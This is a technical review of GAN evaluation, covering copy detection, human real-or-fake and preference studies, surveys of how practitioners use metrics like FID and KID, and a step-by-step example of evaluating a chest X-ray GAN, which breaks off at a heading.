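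A perfect generator doesn't score 1 on authenticity either. A new real sample counts as a copy whenever it and its closest training sample are each other's nearest neighbours. With a large training set, this happens to about two thirds of new samples in one dimension and about half in many dimensions. An authenticity of 0.5 can therefore be ideal, and only a score clearly below that of held-out real data suggests copying.

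All these detectors also depend on the feature extractor, which may place a cropped or recoloured copy far from its original. Bai and colleagues want every paper on a new generator to show generated images beside their nearest training images. Choosing the neighbours by features rather than pixels avoids the problem with small shifts, and showing the closest pairs instead of a random selection is more likely to reveal copies.

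## Human judgement of generated samples

People can judge images without a feature extractor, and researchers usually treat human opinion as the ground truth for realism. People are much worse at noticing missing variety or copied training images than at judging realism, and their judgements of realism change with the design of the study.

### The main procedures

| Procedure | What the judges do | Result |
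|---|---|---|
| Inspection by the author | Look through a grid of samples | An impression and a list of visible faults |
| Real-or-fake test | Label single images as real or generated | An error rate |
| Pairwise preference | Choose the better of two images or two sets | A win rate for each model |
| Rating scale | Give each image a mark | An average mark, called the mean opinion score |
| Expert reading | Do any of these tasks with specialist knowledge | Also a verdict on whether the content is plausible |

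Inspecting samples by eye is free and reveals gross failures immediately. But Borji notes that reviewers are biased and can look at only a limited number of images. Authors inspecting samples also usually know which model made them and hope that it is good. They choose which samples to print, too. If one sample in 20 is convincing, an author can fill a 16-image figure with convincing samples by generating about 320. A printed grid is therefore evidence of typical quality only if the author drew the samples at random and states the truncation setting.

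Rating scales require judges to decide what each mark means, and their standards can drift during a session. *TRIG* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) uses pairwise comparison for this reason, and allows ties so that judges don't have to pick a winner when they see no difference. A model's win rate is its wins plus half its ties, divided by its number of comparisons.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 820 for 41. The Bradley–Terry model reduces the work by giving each generator a strength $s$ and assuming that

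$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A has three times B's strength. If B has twice C's strength, the model predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, even if no judge compared the two. Stein and colleagues preferred a real-or-fake test, which doesn't use pairs, because each generator's score is independent of the others in the study, so researchers can add new generators later.

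### How to read a fooling rate

*GAN-Blot* (2026), which covers synthetic images of western blots (a laboratory test for proteins), defines the fooling rate as the percentage of generated images that experts do not identify as synthetic. This number depends partly on how readily a judge answers "real", and a judge who always does so would give any generator a fooling rate of 100%.

A balanced test, with equal numbers of real and generated images, removes this problem if the score counts errors on both kinds. Suppose a judge cannot tell the two apart and answers "real" with probability $p$. The judge is wrong on a share $p$ of the generated images and a share $1-p$ of the real ones, so the overall error rate is

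$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If a test has equal numbers of real and generated images, a judge who guesses is wrong 50% of the time on average, even if they favor one answer. If 80% of the images are generated, a judge who always answers "fake" is wrong only 20% of the time.

In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), two dermatologists each judged 100 real photographs of melanomas and 100 GAN images. One accepted 9% of the fakes as real and the other accepted 46%. But the first dermatologist also rejected 49% of the real melanomas, compared with 30% for the second. Their overall error rates were 29% and 38%, so much of the gap in accepted fakes came from the first dermatologist's greater reluctance to call images real.

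An error rate of 50% means that these judges could not distinguish the images under these conditions. Careless judges or very small pictures can also produce this rate. Rates above 50% mean that generated images look more real than the real ones. A single judge's error rate also varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation of five percentage points for a judge who guesses on 100 images.

### HYPE

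*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduces a standard test designed to make paid judges' verdicts repeatable. Judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk see images one at a time and label each real or fake, knowing that half come from the GAN and half from its training set.

The timed version borrows a procedure from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive stimuli:

1. Show an image for 500 milliseconds, then flash four noise patterns to stop the judge from processing an afterimage.
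2. Ask whether the image was real, and reveal the correct answer.
3. Shorten the next exposure after a right answer and lengthen it after a wrong one, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds.
4. After 150 images, take the most common exposure time. Repeat for three blocks and average the results.

A longer time means that the generated images are harder to spot. In the untimed version, each judge sees 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the overall error rate.

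To qualify, judges had to classify at least 65% of both the real and the generated images correctly in a separate 100-image test, which someone guessing at random would pass about once in a thousand attempts. They earned $1 for the qualifying test and then two cents for each correct answer, or about $12 an hour. Zhou and colleagues used 30 judges per model because adding more barely narrowed the confidence intervals. The untimed test cost about $60 per model and took each judge ten minutes, compared with $360 and an hour for the timed one.

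The table shows the results for faces. ProGAN is a GAN that increases its image resolution in stages during training, and BEGAN is an earlier design whose discriminator is an autoencoder.

| Generator | Training data | Overall error | Fakes judged real | Photographs judged fake | Timed score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | CelebA, 64 pixels | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 439 ms | 131.7 |
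| ProGAN | CelebA, 64 pixels | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 364 ms | 2.5 |
| BEGAN | CelebA, 64 pixels | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | about 100 ms | 67.7 |
| WGAN-GP | CelebA, 64 pixels | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | about 100 ms | 43.6 |
| StyleGAN, truncated | FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | 27.6% | 28.4% | 26.8% | 363 ms | 13.8 |
| StyleGAN, untruncated | FFHQ, 1,024 pixels | 19.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 241 ms | 4.4 |

The first row shows why the fooling rate is not enough. Judges accepted 62.2% of StyleGAN's 64-pixel faces as real, but they accepted only 60.7% of the photographs, so the two were practically indistinguishable. At 1,024 pixels, on a different face dataset, truncated StyleGAN fooled people far less than half the time.

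Objects were harder for GANs to generate convincingly. For the best of the four GANs on CIFAR-10, people misjudged whether an image was real or generated 23.3% of the time. For BigGAN, this error rate was between 17% and 23% for lemons, Samoyed dogs and libraries, about 7% for French horns and about 2% for baseball players. A single average over classes would not show how poorly BigGAN generated people.

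Across the six face models, the rank correlation between the human scores and FID was −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and truncation explains part of the mismatch. On FFHQ, truncation raised StyleGAN's human score from 19.0% to 27.6% and worsened its FID from 4.4 to 13.8. The judges scored the cleaner faces higher, but FID also measures variety, which truncation reduces, so neither measure was wrong.

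### The 41-model study

Stein and colleagues ran a real-or-fake test on all 41 generators they had used to compare feature extractors. They recruited 1,036 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and collected 207,000 answers. At least 25 people judged each generator. Each person saw images from only one generator, mixed with an equal number of training photographs.

The design follows HYPE's untimed test with several changes. Instead of a qualifying test, everyone did 40 practice trials and learned the right answer after each. They then judged 200 images, still with feedback. This feedback could turn judges into experts midway through the test, but early trials showed no significant difference in error rate between the first and second halves. Pay was £1.80 plus a tenth of a penny per correct answer, so most of it did not depend on performance.

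The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL-2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL-2, stronger guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL-2 have almost the same FID, yet people mistook DiT-XL-2's images for real nearly twice as often. ADM's FID is four times StyleGAN-XL's, but its images were much harder to detect as generated than StyleGAN-XL's. Diffusion models had significantly higher human error rates than GANs on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedroom photographs. On faces the difference was not significant, but the comparison included only one diffusion model, and the best generator was a GAN, StyleNAT, with a human error rate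 of 29.9%.

The faces are a good test of FID because two GANs, InsGen and Projected GAN, tied at 3.46. Their human error rates, however, were 25.5% and 12.0%. This supports Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' suspicion that a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, like Projected GAN's, lowers FID more than it improves the images.

Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric computed on Inception features, including FID, KID and the Inception Score, correlated strongly with the human error rate. Even with newer feature extractors, high nearest-neighbour precision did not consistently accompany a high human error rate, so it is a poor substitute for asking people about realism.

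People may mistake unusual images for fakes, which would unfairly lower the scores of more varied generators. Stein and colleagues checked this on the real photographs, each judged by about 13 people. On ImageNet and faces, people were no more likely to call rare photographs fake. On CIFAR-10 and bedrooms, they were slightly more likely to do so, which the researchers traced to faulty data, such as computer-rendered rooms among the supposed photographs. The link disappeared for bedrooms after they removed the 6% of images that people doubted most.

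People are also more likely to mistake real photographs for fakes when the generated images in the test are better. Judges called 14.5% of real ImageNet photographs fake when the other half of the test came from StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% when it came from the strongly guided DiT-XL-2. The photographs came from the same pool of 2,000 each time.

### FID and perception within one GAN

Stein and colleagues compared different model designs, where FID is weakest. *Beyond FID* (Nierula, Melnik and colleagues, 2026) tested FID within the training of a single face GAN. The study used 30 images from each of 24 checkpoints, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and 720 photographs. Twenty people saw all 1,440 images for 350 milliseconds each and answered "real" or "fake".

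On average, people were less likely to call an image real when it came from a checkpoint with a higher FID. In a statistical model that counted photographs as having an FID of 0, each additional point of FID lowered the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. People also took longer to reject images from checkpoints with a low FID, which suggests that they were less sure of these answers. These results fit the earlier evidence that FID is useful for monitoring a single training run.

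Human judgements differed from FID mostly over details. People rejected faces from checkpoints with a good FID because of badly drawn glasses, odd skin texture or small errors around the eyes, while well-drawn glasses could lead them to accept faces from a worse checkpoint. Nierula and colleagues call these systematic blind spots of FID, but the evidence for that is weaker than for the overall trend. They identified the pattern by inspecting selected images, and FID describes a whole set, so a good checkpoint can produce a bad face without its FID being wrong.

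Individual judges also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.30. Nierula and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of FID with human opinion often used only one to three raters or did not report the number. Jayasumana and colleagues, for example, used three for the comparison in which FID favoured the worse version of Muse.

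### Preference against real photographs

Yang and colleagues used pairwise preference to check whether the generators that beat real photographs on FID also produced images that looked better to people. Voters saw two grids of nine images of the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or a tie. The samples and the left-right order were random, and the model names were hidden. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes, and a tie counted as half a vote for each side.

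In one part, voters compared three generators with versions that Yang and colleagues had trained further on Fréchet distances. Each pair of grids started from the same noise, so the images were directly comparable. Voters preferred the further-trained version in all three cases. In the other part, voters compared generators with ImageNet validation photographs. The strongest generator, pMF-H after the extra training, had a better FID than the photographs (0.77 against 1.68), but voters still preferred the photographs. Its FDr⁶ was 1.89 against 1 for the photographs, which matches the voters' ranking.

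Grids are a harder test for a generator than single images. Stein and colleagues object to judging images in sets because one image can decide the verdict on the whole set. If a tenth of a generator's images have a visible flaw, about 61% of nine-image grids contain at least one flawed image. A generator can therefore clearly lose a vote on grids even if most of its images look real.

Xu, Cui and colleagues compared single images instead. Their 24 participants made 4,800 comparisons between eight ImageNet generators, including StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN, and two sets of photographs, included as a check on the judges. Both sets of photographs ranked clearly above the generators. The generators had win rates around or below 50%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so people could tell real images from generated ones much more easily than they could tell the generators apart.

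FID had a correlation of +0.47 with the human ranking, which is the wrong direction because a lower FID should mean a better image. CMMD reached −0.68, and TRIG itself, a metric that uses the discriminator of a GAN trained on textures, agreed best at −0.75. These correlations cover only nine sets of images, and the instructions told participants to judge surface texture, the property that TRIG measures. The results are therefore better evidence that FID misses texture than evidence about realism in general.

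### Expert readers

For medical or scientific images, ordinary judges may not know what a realistic picture looks like. Borji's example is a GAN meant to produce X-rays showing pneumonia, whose images doctors should check instead of crowd workers. But expertise in the subject does not always help people spot fakes. In *GAN-Blot*, image-processing engineers were better than the domain experts at recognising images from one StyleGAN2 variant, probably because they knew what GAN artifacts look like.

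An average result can also hide a serious fault. Radiologists in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) declined to say which image was synthetic in about 42% of cases, and were right only 50.4% of the time when they did choose. Yet in one group of images from the diffusion model, they identified the synthetic image 80% of the time. When they reviewed these images afterwards, they found specific visual features that showed which were synthetic.

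In *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025), four embryologists judged whether each image of an early embryo was real and then scored its quality. They agreed little about which images were real and more about quality, and they agreed on scores more often for synthetic embryos than for real ones. The paper interprets the higher agreement on synthetic embryos as a sign that the generated images represent each grade clearly. It could also mean that the generator makes textbook examples and leaves out the ambiguous embryos that clinicians see in practice.

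### What judges do not see

The strongly guided DiT-XL-2 had the highest human error rate of the ImageNet models in the 41-model study, 33.0%, but its images were far less varied than real photographs or those from the ordinary DiT-XL-2. Stein and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. With DINOv2 features and 100 images per class, the average score was 15.9 for real photographs, 14.2 for the ordinary DiT-XL-2 and 5.6 for the strongly guided one.

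Copying is even harder for judges to detect. HYPE and the 41-model study both take their real images from the training set, so a program that merely reproduced training photographs would show judges the same kind of images as the real ones. The judges' expected error rate would be 50%, the same as for a perfect generator. They could detect the copying only if they remembered seeing a picture before.

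### Why results are hard to repeat

Viewing time changes what a test can measure. In HYPE's timed version, BEGAN and WGAN-GP tied at the minimum exposure time, while the untimed version separated them. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports that people only narrowly beat chance on portraits, even in conditions that favour careful inspection, and improved little over repeated sessions. People scrolling through social media look for a fraction of a second and are not searching for fakes, so a laboratory error rate probably understates how often such images would fool them.

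Recruitment and pay also differ between studies. Zhou and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers for each correct answer, while Stein and colleagues chose Prolific for its better data and guaranteed payment. Some researchers use friends, colleagues or themselves as judges, which risks bias. Borji notes that small differences in interface, fees and duration often make results difficult to replicate across publications. An error rate of 25% in one study is therefore not comparable with 30% in another unless the protocols match.

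Individual judges often disagree, but averaging over enough people makes a ranking stable within one protocol. When Xu, Cui and colleagues repeatedly split their 24 participants into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a median correlation of 0.92.

Human evaluation is affordable for a final comparison but harder to sustain throughout development. Payments to participants in the 41-model study came to roughly £2,000, before platform fees. At HYPE's price, scoring 20 checkpoints would cost $1,200, and every checkpoint would need new judges, because people who have seen many of a generator's fakes learn to recognise them.

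## How often practitioners use the metrics, and why many do not

Nobody knows what share of the people who train GANs use a quality metric. The only direct survey appears to be a 2019 survey of 47 people, and its published results don't include a percentage. Reviews of research provide counts, but only for published work in a few fields. Evidence on why people don't use metrics is also incomplete. Survey respondents and interviewees have stated some reasons, and the rest are inferences from the software and data that GAN users work with.

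### The AuthorGAN survey

In *AuthorGAN*, Sinha, Sankaran and colleagues (2019) presented a drag-and-drop tool for building GANs without writing code. They surveyed 47 developers, software engineers and researchers to find out what users struggled with. All respondents knew at least a little about GANs, almost a quarter rated themselves as experts, and half had hands-on experience.

Sinha and colleagues write, in one sentence, that evaluation metrics "are not popularly known among GAN users". They say the same of transfer learning, which speeds up training by starting from a network that has already learned a related task. They do not report how many respondents knew a metric, how many used one, or how many relied on the losses or on looking at samples.

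Awareness is also different from use, since someone may know about FID and not use it, or run a program that prints FID without knowing what it means. Half of the respondents had no hands-on experience, so many of them had probably never had a generator to evaluate. That leaves about 24 people whose habits would be informative. Even in a random sample, a percentage based on 24 people could have a margin of error of about 20 points, and Sinha and colleagues do not explain how they chose their respondents.

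The paper's own experiments are clearer evidence of neglect. To demonstrate the tool, the team combined four generators with four discriminators, taken from the original GAN, DCGAN, WGAN and WGAN-GP, and trained all 16 pairs on MNIST digits. They compared the pairs by training time per epoch and by final generator and discriminator losses, and treated the losses as a measure of performance. Final losses cannot show which pair produced the best digits. The team worked at IBM Research and the Indian university IIIT Delhi, so beginners are not the only people who do this. They did write that later versions of the tool should pay attention to evaluation metrics.

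### Impressions from specialists

General surveys of GAN research describe evaluation habits but don't measure how common they are. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019) describes the Inception Score and FID as the most widely used metrics. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs Survey)* (2020) describes evaluation as "still qualitative", meaning that people look at samples, even though several metrics exist. Both can be true, because the Inception Score and FID could be the most popular metrics even if many people used none.

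People who work on generative models for a living seem to use metrics routinely. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports interviews with four such people about their daily work. All four combined metrics with human judgement of samples and said they relied heavily on FID. Four people are too few to estimate a rate, and they worked with several types of model. Still, the contrast with the AuthorGAN respondents makes sense, because a specialist usually has to compare a new model with published scores, while a developer trying out a GAN for a single task does not.

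No one appears to have counted the papers or public code repositories that report only training losses. The closest evidence is a few reviews of how published studies in one field evaluated their models.

### Counts from published studies

The most informative count comes from medical imaging. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025 that used synthetic images to train diagnostic algorithms. In 119 of them, the image generators included a GAN.

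| How the study assessed image quality | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metric only | 63 | 39% |
| Human readers only | 12 | 8% |
| Both | 38 | 24% |
| Neither | 47 | 29% |

The 47 studies in the last row come from all 160 studies, 41 of which did not use a GAN, so between 6 and 47 of them did. This means that between 5% and 39% of the 119 GAN studies reported no check of image quality. If GAN studies were as likely as the others to report no check, the share would be 29%, or about 35 GAN studies.

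All 47 studies did some evaluation, because Folguera-Profitós and colleagues included a study only if it measured how well an algorithm trained on the synthetic images performed. Researchers who already have such a result may feel less need for an image metric, which would make the neglect of metrics look more common than it is among GAN users in general. But the rule also excludes anyone who evaluated nothing, which would make neglect look rarer. The review also left out preprints and conference papers.

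The other 113 studies were not necessarily thorough. The automatic metrics in the review range from FID to pixel-by-pixel comparisons and simple image statistics, so fewer than 101 studies may have compared whole sets of real and generated images. The most common approach was to report only one metric, usually FID. Most of the 50 studies with human readers left out important details of their method. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues want future studies to report the readers' expertise, whether they knew which images were synthetic, and how much they agreed with one another.

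An earlier review found much lower use of FID. *The role of generative adversarial networks in brain MRI* (Ali, Biswas and colleagues, 2022) examined 139 studies published up to September 2021. Eight used FID, and seven asked outside human experts to evaluate the results.

Only about a third of these studies (45) used a GAN to synthesise data. The others used one for tasks such as outlining tumours, diagnosing disease or reconstructing a clear scan from poor measurements. Researchers can compare a reconstruction directly with the true scan, and the two most common measures do this. The structural similarity index (SSIM), used in 53 studies, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of the two images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), used in 49 studies, is based on the average squared difference between the images' pixels.

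When a GAN generates new brain images from noise, there is no true scan to compare them with, so neither measure applies in this way. Even if all eight studies that used FID were among the 45 that synthesised data, only 18% of the 45 would have used it. In the 2026 review, FID was the most common automatic metric. Its use in medical imaging has probably grown since 2021, but the two reviews cover such different studies that comparing them gives only weak evidence of this.

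A GAN paper without a sample-quality metric is not always an example of neglect, because in some fields the generated samples are not the product. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, reviewed 289 publications on defending computer systems with GANs, and a revised version of the review runs to June 2026. In 200 of the publications, the GAN's main role was to detect threats. For example, a GAN trained to reproduce normal network traffic reproduces an attack badly, so a large error signals a possible attack. Researchers can judge such a system by the attacks it catches and the false alarms it raises, and a score for the realism of its output would add little.

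### What tutorials and libraries report by default

Whether people see a quality metric depends partly on the code they start from. On the official website of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, Inkawhich (2018), in *DCGAN Tutorial*, explains how to train a convolutional GAN on photographs of celebrities. The program reports on its progress in two ways:

- Every 50 steps, it prints the two losses and the discriminator's average output on real and on generated images.
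- Every 500 steps, it saves a grid of 64 images, always made from the same noise vectors so that the user can watch them improve.

After five passes through the data, the program plots the loss curves, animates the grids and displays a batch of real faces beside a batch of generated ones. It never calculates a quality metric. The suggestions for further work are to train for longer, change the dataset or architecture, look at other GAN projects, and generate music; none of them involves evaluation.

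The losses in the tutorial's log are easy to misread. The last three generator losses are 5.05, 1.76 and 0.68, although only 100 training steps separate the first from the third. The discriminator loss rose from 0.59 to 1.48 in the last 50 of those steps. On the final logged batch, the discriminator gave real faces an average probability of only 0.31 of being real, while the tutorial tells readers to expect 0.5 in theory. A beginner could still think that training had succeeded, because the final discriminator and generator losses, 1.48 and 0.68, are close to the theoretical optimum of 1.386 and 0.693.

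A lesson on how the two networks train can reasonably leave out metrics. The whole program runs in six and a half minutes, and calculating FID on 50,000 images could roughly double that time. The omission becomes a problem when people use the lesson as a template for a project whose results matter.

Research code can have the opposite default. The help text for NVIDIA's StyleGAN3 training program, *train-help.txt*, lists FID with 50,000 generated images as the default metric, so users who do not want it have to turn it off. According to NVIDIA, the program calculates FID for every network it saves. At the default settings, it saves one after every 200,000 training images and stops after 25 million, so a full run produces about 125 FID scores.

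Other software leaves it to the user to turn on metrics. *stylegan3 fun*, a modified version of the StyleGAN3 code, changed the default to no metrics, with a note to users that there was "no need to worry about this one". In MMGeneration, a library of generative models, users who want precision and recall must add lines given in the documentation to a configuration file.

*Building a Customizable GAN Package Tool in Python* (Astor, Costello and colleagues, 2022) describes a package that requires more work from users. It records and plots training statistics, but users who want a different metric have to program it themselves. Its functions for evaluating a model only run the network on a given input and return the output.

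*Album cover art image generation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Perez Stoppa, 2022), an undergraduate thesis from Barcelona, used both kinds of code to train two types of GAN on the same collection of about 80,000 album covers. The first GAN used the code from the PyTorch tutorial. Perez Stoppa trained it with and without changes to the image normalisation and initial weights, and compared the versions by their loss curves and sample grids. The samples looked much the same, so the main evidence that the changes had helped was a steadier loss curve.

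The second GAN was StyleGAN2, which also has a setting for metrics. Perez Stoppa left it at the default, and the thesis reports an FID curve that levelled off partway through training and a score of 24.28 for the final network. Perez Stoppa had planned from the start to use FID for StyleGAN2 and treated the tutorial GAN as practice, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of defaults. It does show how little work FID takes when the program already includes it.

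Tutorials cannot fully explain why many practitioners do not use the metrics. Only 14% of the AuthorGAN respondents had learned about GANs from courses and tutorials. The largest group, almost 30%, had learned from research papers, where the Inception Score and FID were already common by 2019.

### Missing knowledge and difficult code

The AuthorGAN survey provides much stronger evidence that GANs are hard to build than that practitioners neglect metrics. Of the 47 respondents, 72% had run into problems. The most commonly named problem by far was that coding was very difficult (64%), followed by a lack of data and not understanding GANs (13% each). Even among respondents who rated themselves competent or expert, 73% had found it hard to code a GAN or had given up.

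These answers are about building GANs, so their link to evaluation is a plausible inference. Someone who has spent weeks getting two networks to train together may be satisfied when recognisable pictures appear. Computing FID then means downloading another network and getting settings right, such as the resizing method and the reference set.

Some people know the metrics by name but misunderstand what they measure. Astor and colleagues describe FID as the similarity of a single image to a larger dataset, but it compares two sets of images. Perez Stoppa defines FID as a combination of the classifier's confidence about each image and the variety of its predicted classes, which describes the Inception Score. Astor and colleagues also recommend Parzen windows, seven years after Theis and colleagues showed that this method can rank models badly. Perez Stoppa and Astor's group were all students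 who had spent months on GANs, so a developer with less time could easily know less.

Lack of knowledge is the best-documented reason practitioners neglect the metrics, based on the AuthorGAN finding and two student reports. Two reports are too few to show how common such errors are.

### Small datasets

A generator can produce any number of images, but researchers have a fixed number of real ones, and medical researchers often have very few. Among the brain MRI studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed, 33 used between 100 and 1,000 images, 25 used between 1,000 and 10,000, and only three reported more than 10,000.

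With small samples, finite-sample bias can give a good generator a misleadingly high FID, and reviewers may hold that score against the paper. KID avoids this bias, but a researcher who knows only FID may conclude that no metric will work.

This would be a sensible reason to leave FID out, but nobody seems to have asked researchers whether it was their reason. In the AuthorGAN survey, respondents who complained about a lack of data probably meant data for training GANs rather than for evaluating them.

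### Features that do not suit the data

ImageNet features suit X-rays poorly, but this does not seem to stop many medical researchers from using the standard metrics. FID was the most common automatic metric in the 2026 review, ahead of measures that do not depend on ImageNet. With medical images, the mismatch seems to lead to poor evaluation more often than to no evaluation.

An image network cannot process tables or time series without a conversion that may make little sense. In *On the Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks By Discriminative Models*, Torfi, Beyki and Fox (2020) point out that many of the metrics are specific to computer vision and hard to apply elsewhere. Their alternative needs no pretrained classifier because it trains Siamese networks, two copies of one network that learn to judge whether two inputs are similar.

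Looking at the samples doesn't help much either. Ghosheh, Li and Zhu (2022) observe in *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks for Electronic Health Records* that people can judge images and text by looking at them, while the quality of generated records is hard to assess. One record may combine a patient's age, sex, diagnoses and laboratory results with hourly heart-rate readings. A row of such values can look normal and still contain an impossible combination, and a doctor reading one row at a time would not notice that a rare diagnosis had disappeared from the dataset.

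People who generate tables therefore have a stronger excuse for neglecting the metrics than people who generate photographs. Instead, they usually use statistics to compare individual columns and the relationships between them, or test the data on a practical task.

### Distrust of the metrics

All four specialists interviewed for *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* were dissatisfied with FID as a main metric, and all had seen cases where they felt it disagreed with human judgement. Two considered human evaluation the best practice for judging image quality. One thought FID was much better than the Inception Score but said that no gold standard existed.

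Published comparisons give practitioners some reason to neglect the metrics. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* compares the Inception Score, MMD and FID with the judgements of 12 people, using DCGAN, BEGAN and ProGAN trained on celebrity faces. All three metrics ranked the GANs in the same order, but the people ranked them differently. This is a reason for caution, but three GANs are too few to show how often metrics and people disagree.

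Distrust has not stopped specialists from using FID, however. The four interviewees kept using it and also looked at samples. The main effect of distrust may be that researchers have developed more metrics. According to *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2023), they developed many because they could not agree on a universal one. There is no direct evidence that people who use no metric avoid them out of distrust. Many GAN users hardly know the metrics, so distrust is unlikely to be the main reason for most non-users.

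A related problem, which may matter more outside research, is that one score means little without another to compare it with. Perez Stoppa planned to judge the album-cover model by comparing its FID of 24.28 with scores that the same GAN had reached on other datasets. Those scores came from different reference images, so the comparison could not show whether the model's score was good. A developer with one model and one dataset may reasonably find a grid of samples more useful than a single FID score. This is also an inference about motives, but it fits the fact that specialists mostly use FID to compare models or checkpoints.

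### A test on the real task

Many people train a GAN to get more data for another model, such as a classifier that has too few examples of a rare disease. They can test directly whether the generated data improve that model, which no image metric measures.

Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues argue for this approach in cybersecurity, where 44 of the 289 publications they reviewed used GANs mainly to add or balance training data. Generated network traffic can match the statistics of real traffic but break protocol rules, so that it could never occur. Other samples may look imperfect overall but help a detector distinguish attacks from normal traffic. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues therefore require evidence that the generated data improve performance on real data not used in training.

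This is the best reason to leave out an image metric, and it may explain why some of the 47 medical studies reported no image-quality check. The review is not enough to confirm this, because the other 113 studies also had a result on a practical task and still reported image quality.

A test on the task can replace an image metric only if it isolates the GAN's contribution, and the cybersecurity studies often fail to do that. Of the 231 publications with original experiments, 89.6% compared their system with another method, but only 13.4% reported an ablation, which removes one component to measure its contribution, and only 6.9% repeated their runs. If a team adds generated attacks and also changes the classifier, and the detector improves by one percentage point, a single run cannot show whether the GAN, the new classifier or chance was responsible. The true rates for the field may differ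 from these percentages, because the reviewers could not obtain the full text of 410 of the 718 reports they looked for.

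## Evaluating a GAN step by step

No single score can show whether a GAN is good enough for a particular job, so an evaluation has to combine several checks. The steps below follow a hypothetical hospital team that wants a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The team has 7,000 X-rays, each from a different patient, and a fifth of them show pneumonia. It plans to train a GAN on 5,000 of the X-rays and add the generated images to the classifier's training set. The GAN takes a label, "pneumonia" or "normal", and generates a matching image.

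### Split the data

Before any training, the team sets aside 2,000 X-rays. It uses 1,000 as the reference set for the image metrics and saves the other 1,000 for the final test of the classifier. The sets are separate because the team will use the metrics to choose between GANs, and testing the classifier on the same X-rays that guided that choice would make the results look better than they should.

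If some patients had several X-rays, the team would have to keep each patient's images in the same part of the data split. *A Deep Learning Approach for Classifying Benign, Malignant, and Borderline Ovarian Tumors* splits its data this way and scores the classifier only on real images. *A hybrid ConvNeXt-ViT framework with differential evolution optimization for breast cancer classification* also trains its GAN only on the training patients. If the GAN were trained on test patients too, information about them could reach the classifier through the generated images. Folguera-Profitós and colleagues found weaknesses in this separation of training and test patients among the 160 medical studies they reviewed.

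### Compare real images with real images

Next, the team draws 1,000 training X-rays at random, computes their Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to the reference set, and repeats this 20 times. KID suits this sample size because it has no finite-sample bias. The average should be close to zero. If it is clearly higher, the training and reference sets differ, perhaps because they came from different X-ray machines, and the team has to redo the split.

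If two GANs' KID scores differ by less than the spread of the 20 values, KID cannot show which GAN is better.

If the team also reports FID, it needs a baseline at the same sample size. Lucic and colleagues compared two sets of 10,000 real images and got baseline FIDs from 1.25 for MNIST to 5.19 for CIFAR-10. With only 1,000 images, the baseline would be much higher.

Some researchers divide the distance between generated and real images by the distance between two sets of real images. Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, did this for 16 versions of StyleGAN2 trained on four kinds of medical image. Their baseline was the distance between two random halves of the real images. Their best chest X-ray generator was 7.68 times as far from the real images as the halves were from each other. On liver scans, the best generator's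 ratio was 0.78. Each half contained only half the real images, which probably inflated the baseline, and the low ratio cannot mean that the generator beat real data.

### Choose the features

Woodland and colleagues found evidence against preferring feature extractors trained on medical images for X-rays. They compared seven networks trained on ImageNet with four trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Three radiologists ranked the four chest X-ray generators, and all seven ImageNet networks produced the same ranking.

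The RadImageNet networks produced conflicting rankings. One ranked a generator best even though a radiologist had seen obviously distorted anatomy in several of its images. RadImageNet's lack of X-rays could explain this, but the networks also produced poor rankings on liver CT scans, which RadImageNet does cover.

The evidence is limited to a few generators. The paper also describes the correlation between human ratings and one ImageNet network, SwAV, as significant, but the p-value was 0.064 and the paper's threshold was 0.05.

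The team therefore computes KID twice, with Inception-v3 and with SwAV, using 1,000 generated images and the 1,000 reference X-rays. If the same GAN scores better both times by more than the baseline spread, the team keeps it. If the two results disagree, the team uses the later steps to choose. Small differences deserve little weight in any case, since *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* describes KID as too noisy to be reliable even with about 1,000 images per class.

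### Check realism and variety separately

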